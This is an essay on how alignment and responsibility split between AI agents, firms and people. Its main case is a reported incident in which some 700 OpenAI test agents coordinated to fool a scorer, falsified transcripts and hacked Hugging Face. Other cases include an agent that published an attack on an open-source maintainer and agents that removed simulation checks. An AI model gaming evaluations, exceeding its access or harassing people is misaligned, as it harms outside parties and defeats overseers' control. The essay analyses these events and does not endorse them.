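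The vetoed email looks like a case of moral judgment guiding action, which List requires of a moral agent, but most agents' judgments had little effect on the attack itself. People would blame a human hacker more if the hacker had written that the attack was unethical. The same words are harder to interpret when they come from a language model, which may have learned to write about ethics without learning to act on it. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for similar cheating, which may explain why its scruples had so little effect on its actions.

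### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had unusual access, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training from what they could investigate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They acknowledge that they knew while drafting the report that it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by what they wrote.

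The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The rest ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not question. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators suspect it made the agents look more honest and better coordinated than they were, and they cannot rule out that it lied. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts while practising how to deceive the scorer.

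The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the table of motives, which depends on one model's reading of another's reasoning.

### What the staff and the company knew

Since the conduct of OpenAI's staff was outside the investigation, most of the evidence about it comes from the company. In its longer technical report, OpenAI describes three warnings before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
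- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using a message board during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. It says the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. The case resembles the scooter company's ten reports of frayed brake cables, because different people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem and the company had reasonable access to all of those parts.

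The staff running the tests wanted to learn how dangerous OpenAI's models were so that the company could choose suitable safeguards. But OpenAI had trained its internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, then gave it tasks that might be impossible and left out many of the protections it uses for customers. It already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

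OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of events, and the agents did exploit previously unknown software flaws. This is a fair excuse for not foreseeing their exact route, but a weaker one for not foreseeing that they might escape, because agents had escaped in the same kind of test less than two weeks earlier.

The on-call staff of 27 June would be easy to scapegoat because they had the clearest chance to stop a test. How much blame they deserve depends on what they could see that day and on their instructions. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July had more evidence and probably more time. Even so, the published evidence suggests at most carelessness, whereas a human who broke into Hugging Face would be to blame for a deliberate attack. This shortfall in blame may be a responsibility gap in List's sense.

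OpenAI is a better candidate for blame than any one employee. It had people who could stop a test, tools that could have caught the agents, and repeated warnings, so it meets the conditions for blame more clearly than the ferry company did. But its fault would also be a failure to prevent the attack, since it never adopted the agents' plan.

### One agent, several teams or a crowd

The agents on the message board acted as an organised group rather than just a crowd. They shared the aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer, and they divided the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received assignments directly or indirectly from the main organiser. The agents also invented rules for telling each other to wait, vetoing a plan and deciding who owned a shared resource. In one team, only one member was supposed to change a certain file. When the file vanished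 and that member did not reply, another member announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file.

On the morning of 11 July, once one agent had confirmed a way into Hugging Face, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. This rise does not settle whether they were a single collective agent, because separate agents pursuing their own ends would also have joined in on learning that one of them had found a way in.

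The agents' sacrifices are stronger evidence that they were not each acting only for themselves. Several ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something about the scorer. One promised to run such an experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its word. But many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

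The agents also had many conflicts. Some ignored requests to wait and overwrote each other's work. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent, after which some agents began to sign their messages. The main organiser of the work on the scorer did not lead the attack, and lost interest in it when the attack turned up nothing useful for the organiser's own project. OpenAI likewise concludes that the swarm was not "a perfectly coherent intelligence".

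The agents are probably best described as several teams in a large joint action. Some of the teams may have come close to being group agents, but the 700 agents had no common procedure for deciding what to do. The causal test described earlier, which ignores how a group reaches its decisions, might give a different answer, but nobody has applied it to this case. It would be informative to tell some of the agents that the scorer checked only their answers, and see whether the whole group stopped.

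This matters less here than in the case of the trading programs, because many individual agents did things for which a human would be to blame.

### How OpenAI responded

In July, OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

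OpenAI published its account on 26 August, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have acted on some of the early signs. By then it had shut down the internal model and paused part of the training of its newest models. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all tests where its more capable models can use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A rule like this might have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

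These are the kinds of steps Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recommend for closing a control gap. Whether OpenAI has properly answered for the attack is more disputed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company in September. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, OpenAI explained itself at length to the public without doing the same for the official who was entitled to question it.

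### Criminal law and the two lawsuits

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had this intention or knowledge. The security expert Marcus Hutchins makes this point in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, noting that the crime is to hack a website "knowingly" and that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear.

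Some of the agents seemed to know that they had no permission, but an AI agent cannot be guilty of a crime, and its knowledge is hard to attribute to OpenAI. If the models were the company's tool, only the intentions of the people using them would matter, and those people intended a test. The law does not treat AI agents as employees. If it did, an American court might attribute their guilty knowledge to the company through vicarious liability, although the agents' own remarks that the attack was out of scope would count against this.

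Treating the models as a tool is more useful in a civil case, because a company can be negligent in how it uses a dangerous tool. Hugging Face could cite the warnings in May, June and July, the missing monitors and the decision to resume testing. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew of and that nobody could have foreseen the ones the agents found next. Hugging Face might also struggle to recover all its costs, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases.

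Two lawsuits had become public by early December 2026, and Hugging Face filed neither. LASST, a nonprofit law group, filed the first on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes LASST's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control and "straightforwardly violated California law". OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

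California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. Stanciuc reports that the complaint mentions more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents during tests. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Like Sheen's charge against the ferry company, this one concerns the firm as a whole. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a reason to regulate the other labs too, but it is a poor defence of running the tests without the monitors.

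The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. Eighty incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, but the total could be far higher if the court counts every person whom OpenAI misled. There appear to have been no criminal charges or settlements by early December.

Some existing laws therefore fit the case better than others. A prosecution under hacking statutes needs a guilty person, and there may be none, but California does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. AB 316 probably also prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defense that its agents acted autonomously. The civil claims are simpler than Leila's because one company trained the models, ran the tests and owned the service where the agents met. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700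 different customers, Hugging Face would have had much more trouble working out whom to sue.

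## Whether alignment and responsibility must attach to the same entity

METR's investigation classed the attack on Hugging Face as a "misalignment incident", as Großmann notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). That is a judgment about OpenAI's agents, but California sued the company. If both were right, one entity was misaligned and another has to answer for the harm. An argument that this is impossible might go as follows:

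1. Only an agent can be misaligned, and only an agent can be responsible.
2. Every harm that is more than an accident has an agent behind it whose aims were wrong.
3. An agent whose aims were wrong is misaligned.
4. The agent whose wrong aims led to a harm is responsible for it.
5. So whenever a harm is more than an accident, the same entity is both misaligned and responsible.

People often attribute bad aims and blame to the same person. If a nurse steals a patient's painkillers, her aims were wrong and she is to blame. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) also treats the question of who is responsible for an autonomous AI's actions as an aspect of alignment. But the argument that alignment and responsibility must attach to the same entity is much weaker for firms and AI agents, and where it fails depends on which kind of alignment is meant.

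### The argument under each kind of alignment

If alignment is motivational, only an agent can be misaligned, because only an agent has goals. If alignment is behavioural, a group that is not itself an agent can also be misaligned. The hundred pharmacies whose ordering agents cause a second shortage of antibiotics are such a group, because together they fall short of any reasonable standard for supplying hospitals. The claim about responsibility is also too simple, because blame requires a moral agent but a shell company with no aims of its own can be liable.

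Harm can also occur without wrong aims. The ferry company did not want its ship to sink. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a similar point using a model from economics in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. Even if both want the same thing, the agent may do something the principal doesn't want because one of them lacks information that the other has. For example, a program that plans delivery routes may share its owner's aim of keeping drivers safe but send them over a bridge that only the drivers know is icy. LaCroix counts such cases as alignment problems too, so the term can cover much more than an agent's aims. Whether the program's conduct was misaligned depends on whether it was supposed to avoid ice or to make good use of the information it had.

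An agent with wrong aims is not always responsible for the harm it does. If someone trains a guard dog to attack every stranger, the dog has a wrong aim and its conduct is unacceptable, but it is not to blame for biting the postman.

The argument works for the nurse because she has the aims, acts on them and can judge them. In a company that uses AI agents, the agents may have aims and act on them while only people can judge whether those aims are wrong. Alignment and responsibility can then attach to different entities.

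Alignment and responsibility are still connected, because blame implies behavioural misalignment if alignment is judged by a moral standard of conduct. Anyone who is to blame for an act has done something wrong, and so has fallen short of that standard. But behavioural misalignment does not imply blame, as the dog example shows, and liability without fault does not imply misalignment of either kind.

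### Four combinations

An entity can therefore be misaligned, responsible, both or neither. In this table, "misaligned" means having the wrong aims.

| | Responsible | Not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned** | A bank adopts a policy of selling poor households loans that they will have to refinance | A team of AI agents pursues a goal its owner never intended and cannot judge whether it is wrong |
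| **Not misaligned** | A hospital gives well-behaved agents one night to write a program for choosing treatments, then uses it untested | A hospital's agent orders approved gloves, and a patient has an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen |

The bank's policy gives it an aim that conflicts with its customers' interests. If the bank has a compliance office that could have recognised this and stopped the sales, it meets the conditions for blame. The directors who adopted the policy may also be to blame.

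*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed series of physics simulations. Suppose instead that a team of agents takes on this job but, because of a flaw in its training, aims only to make the simulations finish. The team removes the checks that keep stopping the simulations, and engineers then rely on false results. A human scientist would have a reason to hesitate, because she knows others may later ask her to explain herself. With an AI system, according to the paper, "the response happens around the system", for instance when engineers restrict or replace it.

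Calling a team misaligned is useful even if the team is not fit for blame, because it warns the engineers that the team may work around a fix. A team that can no longer remove the checks, for example, may shorten the simulations instead. Calling the team merely faulty would not give this warning, since a faulty valve does not look for another way to leak.

The hospital wants to treat patients well. Its agents do nothing wrong, since they write the best program they can in one night and warn that nobody has tested it. The hospital is to blame because it ignores an obvious risk. It belongs in this part of the table only if alignment is motivational, so that its acceptable aims make it aligned despite its unacceptable conduct.

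Bad instructions may also make agents behave worse. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested a language model on identical scenarios with and without an instruction to pursue profit. With the instruction, the model rated problems as less severe and was 13.9 percentage points less likely to report them to the company's board. The paper calls this an alignment failure. That description fits if the directors wanted to hear bad news, but if they preferred not to know, the model did what they wanted and they are more to blame.

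*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites Gebru and Torres for the objection that presenting "misaligned" AI as a threat helps the companies that build and use such AI avoid accountability. This is a real danger, but mainly if people assume that the misaligned entity must also be the responsible one. Without that assumption, they can call OpenAI's agents misaligned and still blame OpenAI.

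In the glove case, nobody had the wrong aims or took an unreasonable risk. The hospital should still explain to the patient what happened, and the manufacturer may have to pay compensation under product liability law.

### What a harmful outcome can prove

The allergic reaction also illustrates one of Großmann's main points, that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may avoid it by luck. If people can decide afterwards what a system was supposed to do, they can call almost any bad result unintended, and "misaligned" then means little more than "something went wrong". Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did great harm, that system would count as misaligned under a test based on consequences,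 although it had done what people wanted at the time. Courts avoid this hindsight in negligence cases by asking what a defendant could have known before acting. Großmann thinks people should likewise judge alignment against a target fixed in advance.

A written attack by an AI agent in early 2026 illustrates what can happen without an agreed target for alignment. The agent, MJ Rathbun, wrote code for scientific software. After Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib, rejected its code, it published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. In AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent did this on its own initiative. The agent's anonymous operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. A file that defined the agent's personality told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down",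 but also, in cruder words, not to be obnoxious. Shambaugh describes the attack both as misaligned behaviour and as consistent with the file's "core truths". Both descriptions are reasonable, because nobody had settled whether the agent should answer to the whole file, the operator's wishes or ordinary decency.

The best reply to Großmann is that outcomes can be strong evidence without being proof. Suppose 10 per cent of AI teams are misaligned, and misaligned teams cause a certain kind of harm in 20 per cent of their projects, compared with 2 per cent for aligned teams. If a team causes such a harm once, the chance that it is misaligned rises from 10 to about 53 per cent. If it does so again in an unrelated project, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. A hospital would be wrong to ignore this evidence just because no single failure was conclusive.

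Fixing a target in advance can also make a harmful system look aligned. If a bank's only target for its lending program is to predict which borrowers will default, the program may meet that target while rejecting almost every applicant from one neighbourhood. The rejected applicants then have a complaint about the target rather than the program, and the people who chose the target should have to defend it.

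### Why parts and wholes get different verdicts

A group and its members often have to meet different standards. Suppose each agent in a team makes a serious mistake only once in 10,000 steps, which is good enough for a single agent. If nine agents each take 100 steps per project and their mistakes are independent, about 9 per cent of the team's projects will contain at least one serious mistake. A hospital that can accept serious mistakes in only 1 per cent of projects should therefore reject the team, although every agent meets its own standard.

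Alignment also depends on how the parts fit together. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), another account of Shen and colleagues' experiments, concludes that alignment "does not compose by default". The same is true of a single agent's actions over time. In one of Großmann's examples, a small group of hackers is trying to break into a system it doesn't understand. An AI agent explains how the system works, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they may make the break-in possible.

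A good group can also have members with narrower aims. Two opposing lawyers who each want only to win may help a court reach a just verdict. So inspectors cannot infer that a group is aligned from the alignment of its members, or the reverse.

Responsibility passes between groups and their members differently from alignment. If a bank has a harmful policy, we can infer little about its clerks' aims. But we have reason to look for the people who enacted, authorised or designed the policy, and they may be responsible even if their own aims were harmless.

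Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, argue that aligning each agent separately is not enough. They give the example of automated vehicles that all receive the message "slow down due to road conditions" but interpret it differently, so their movements are no longer coordinated. They want designers to aim for agreement across the whole system, meaning that the agents understand each other and their joint behaviour fits human values. They assessed ten uses of multi-agent systems, including software development and financial trading. None had safeguards against attack, and only one, a simulation of a society, fully met their standard for agreement.

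Hu and colleagues are right about alignment, but they use "responsibility" in their title in an unusual sense. They define it as a system's capacity to stay in agreement with human values while achieving its goals, in a way that people can measure and trace. This is a quality of a system, like reliability, and a group of vehicles could have it and still, after a rare crash, leave the victims with nobody to ask for an explanation. Hu and colleagues assign people tasks at each stage, from regulators who set limits before anyone builds the system to monitors who watch it in use. But this does not settle who must answer if, for example, the monitors see a problem that only the developers can fix.

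Changing one part can also solve some problems of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues note that their experiments and Naumov and Tao's mathematics point to a similar remedy, giving one agent authority over the outcome. A safety lead is a single agent whose job covers the whole system. Designers should therefore care about what individual agents do, provided that at least one of them considers more than its own part.

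Großmann doubts that aligning the whole group would solve the problem either. An aligned team will work with other teams, people and institutions, and that larger system may still cause harm. In Großmann's view, alignment therefore has to be re-established at each level.

This seems true, but moving a problem can be useful. If a hospital aligns its team of agents, fewer patients die, even if competition between hospitals causes other harms. The problem may also move to a level where institutions can deal with it. Voters can replace a government that regulates hospitals badly, while nobody votes on the rules of an agents' message board. Großmann does not propose to abandon alignment, and wants those who deploy AI agents, enable their actions or give them resources to remain identifiable and accountable. This fits the view that alignment and responsibility can belong to different entities,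 since a hospital can be accountable for its agents' part in a wider harm even if they are aligned.

### Are firms misaligned AI?

If firms can be agents with goals, they may be misaligned much as AI systems can be. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay that a superintelligent AI that stops at nothing to reach its goal is really a picture of unchecked capitalism. Slate Star Codex's reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), agrees that firms and such an AI would both pursue simple goals while ignoring much of what people value. For example, a social media company can employ thousands of people who value time with their friends, yet the company has no incentive to act on this. But the reply denies that the likeness makes AI any less dangerous, and points out that nuclear fusion plants would resemble stars, which nobody takes as proof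 that such plants are impossible. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risks of AI, but it does not answer Chiang's criticism of firms.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* finds several differences that make firms less dangerous than the AI systems people fear:

- A firm is made of people, who would refuse to do some things. Even the staff of a tobacco company would object if its plans required everyone's death, including their own.
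- Firms don't pursue one goal consistently. An executive may pass up a profit to avoid prison, for example.
- They are often no cleverer than their best employee. If a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest player choose the moves.
- Rival firms, governments and the public hold them in check, and much of this pressure falls on managers personally.

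These differences matter less for a team of AI agents that are each well behaved, so the comparison with firms is more useful for such a team than for a single superintelligent machine. Members of the team, like members of a firm, might object to a terrible plan. But as in a firm, their objections may have no effect, and the team may work much faster than the people who are supposed to check it.

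It also raises the question of what a firm should be aligned to. Roberto Tallarita, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), compares AI alignment to the central problem of corporate governance, because investors, like programmers, cannot write rules for every situation. On this view, a firm is aligned if it does what its investors want. The bank that sells exploitative loans may then be fully aligned, even though it acts against its borrowers' interests.

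LaCroix argues that alignment is always relative to somebody and a matter of degree. LaCroix contrasts "shareholders", a broad term for those who build, run, use or profit from a system, with "stakeholders", the people it affects. A system can serve one group well and the other badly. Anyone who calls a firm aligned would then have to say with whom and how closely.

The law is another possible target for alignment, but a firm can obey the law and still do great harm where the law is weak. Making firms pay for all the harm they do would help, but *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) points out that the economy would still not be fully aligned with human values. A drug company that paid for all its pollution might still ignore a disease that affects only people too poor to buy medicine.

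Blame is not relative in this way. Doing exactly what its investors wanted does not excuse the bank, because the moral reasons against exploiting borrowers still apply to it. The argument that alignment and responsibility must attach to the same entity therefore works best if the alignment target is morality itself and the entity is a moral agent with no excuse. A firm with a harmful policy and a working compliance office may fit this description, but most AI agents probably do not.

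### Responsibility and the power to correct

Even if the misaligned entity and the responsible one can be different, they should be connected. If a team of agents keeps harming patients, a person who has no influence on the team can do little good by answering for it. It is therefore more plausible to require only that whoever answers for a system be able to change how it behaves.

Several writers have defended something close to this. According to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), a number of authors think the main purpose of accountability is control, and explanations of failures also help a system to improve. A person who can change nothing serves neither purpose well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, laid the foundations for a theory of how people can remain in control of autonomous systems, and so morally responsible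 for them. The theory has two conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain as follows:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of people, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to the temperature.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands what it can do and the moral importance of its effects.

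The theory of meaningful human control requires both tracking, which is a condition on the system, and tracing, which is a condition on the people who control it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the degree to which the system's behaviour is aligned with those people's reasons and goals, which makes it a kind of alignment.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. In one of their examples, an employer uses an AI system to score candidates' recorded video interviews. The employer chooses the pass mark but is not told how the system calculates the scores. If the system marks people down for their tone of voice, the employer can lower the pass mark or stop using the system, but it cannot correct the scoring. The employer should therefore answer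 for its decision to use the system, and the developer for the scores, unless the developer gives the employer the means to check and correct them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites Fraser and Suzor's view that the responsible entity must have both power and knowledge at the same time. An engineer who discovers a fault cannot fix it without access to the system, and a manager with access will not fix a fault she doesn't know about. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that after an incident, firms tend to hold responsible the engineer who approved the action, watched the system or happened to be on call, even if that engineer had no authority to stop it or no time to act. It recommends moving the responsibility to whoever already has the controls. A firm could also give the engineer the controls.

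The weaker claim concerns who should answer for a system from now on, and does not excuse anyone for what they have already done. A director who approved a dangerous program and then retired can no longer change it but may still be to blame. Having power over a system is also not enough to make someone answerable for what it does. An electricity company, for example, could stop a data centre's agents by cutting off the supply.

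The claim could also encourage firms to give up control to avoid responsibility. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) describes organisations that buy AI agents and remain responsible for their decisions, but have lost the controls they once used to govern such decisions. If losing control ended their responsibility, these organisations would have little reason to regain it. They should therefore have to answer for handing over decisions without keeping a way to correct them.

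### When nobody seems to have control

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, firms and AI systems make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries, unless the arrangement changes. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with professionals who work on AI, they list 20 conditions that contribute to this, such as giving someone formal responsibility but no authority to intervene. They found 17 of the 20 in the OpenClaw case, which involved the open-source software that ran the agent MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, the agent was at first the only visible party, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week.

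The operator in this case could have shut the agent down at any time but left it running for six days after the attack. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The companies that supplied its models had less control, since the operator switched between them and none could see everything the agent did. The problem was less a lack of control than the lack of a way to connect the harm to the operator. A rule that every such agent must have a traceable operator would have helped more than a new theory of responsibility.

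A harder case would be an agent that copies itself from one rented server to another after its owner has died. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that the law could sanction the AI itself when nobody can find a responsible owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that if AI agents held their assets through A-corps, the law could confiscate a misaligned A-corp's assets or dissolve it. The misaligned entity would then also be the liable one.

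This would satisfy the weaker claim by giving courts the power to correct a system that no person controlled. But the threat of losing its assets would work only if the agent needed them and could not hide them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that AI agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable even to their owners, so there is little reason to expect them to respond better to a court. Nobody can properly answer for what such an agent does next if nobody can stop it. People can still answer for having released it, and the law could require companies that rent out servers to shut it down when they find it.

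### When agency is partial but liability is not

A team of AI agents can count as one agent to a greater or lesser degree, but a court has to find someone either liable or not. Suppose the law made a team liable in its own right if it scored at least 0.5 on some measure of collective agency. Adding a sentence to the agents' instructions might raise the score from 0.49 to 0.51, so the owner could choose whichever side of the threshold was cheaper, even though the injured patients would have suffered the same harm either way. The weaker claim avoids this problem because it depends on who can change the team's behaviour, whether or not the team is one agent.

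Control over AI agents comes in degrees. A hospital can rewrite its agents' instructions and test what they produce, but it cannot retrain the model they run on. The model's developer can retrain it but may never see the hospital's instructions. A court that looked for a single party in full control would find none, and patients harmed by the agents might get no compensation.

It would be better to settle in advance what each party must answer for. The hospital could answer for how its agents divide their work and for testing the result, and the developer for how the model responds to ordinary instructions. If both failed, patients could claim the full amount from either, and the two could then divide the cost according to what each could have prevented. If a simple test by the hospital would have caught nine in ten dangerous errors, and retraining the model would have removed only three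 in ten, the hospital should probably pay more.
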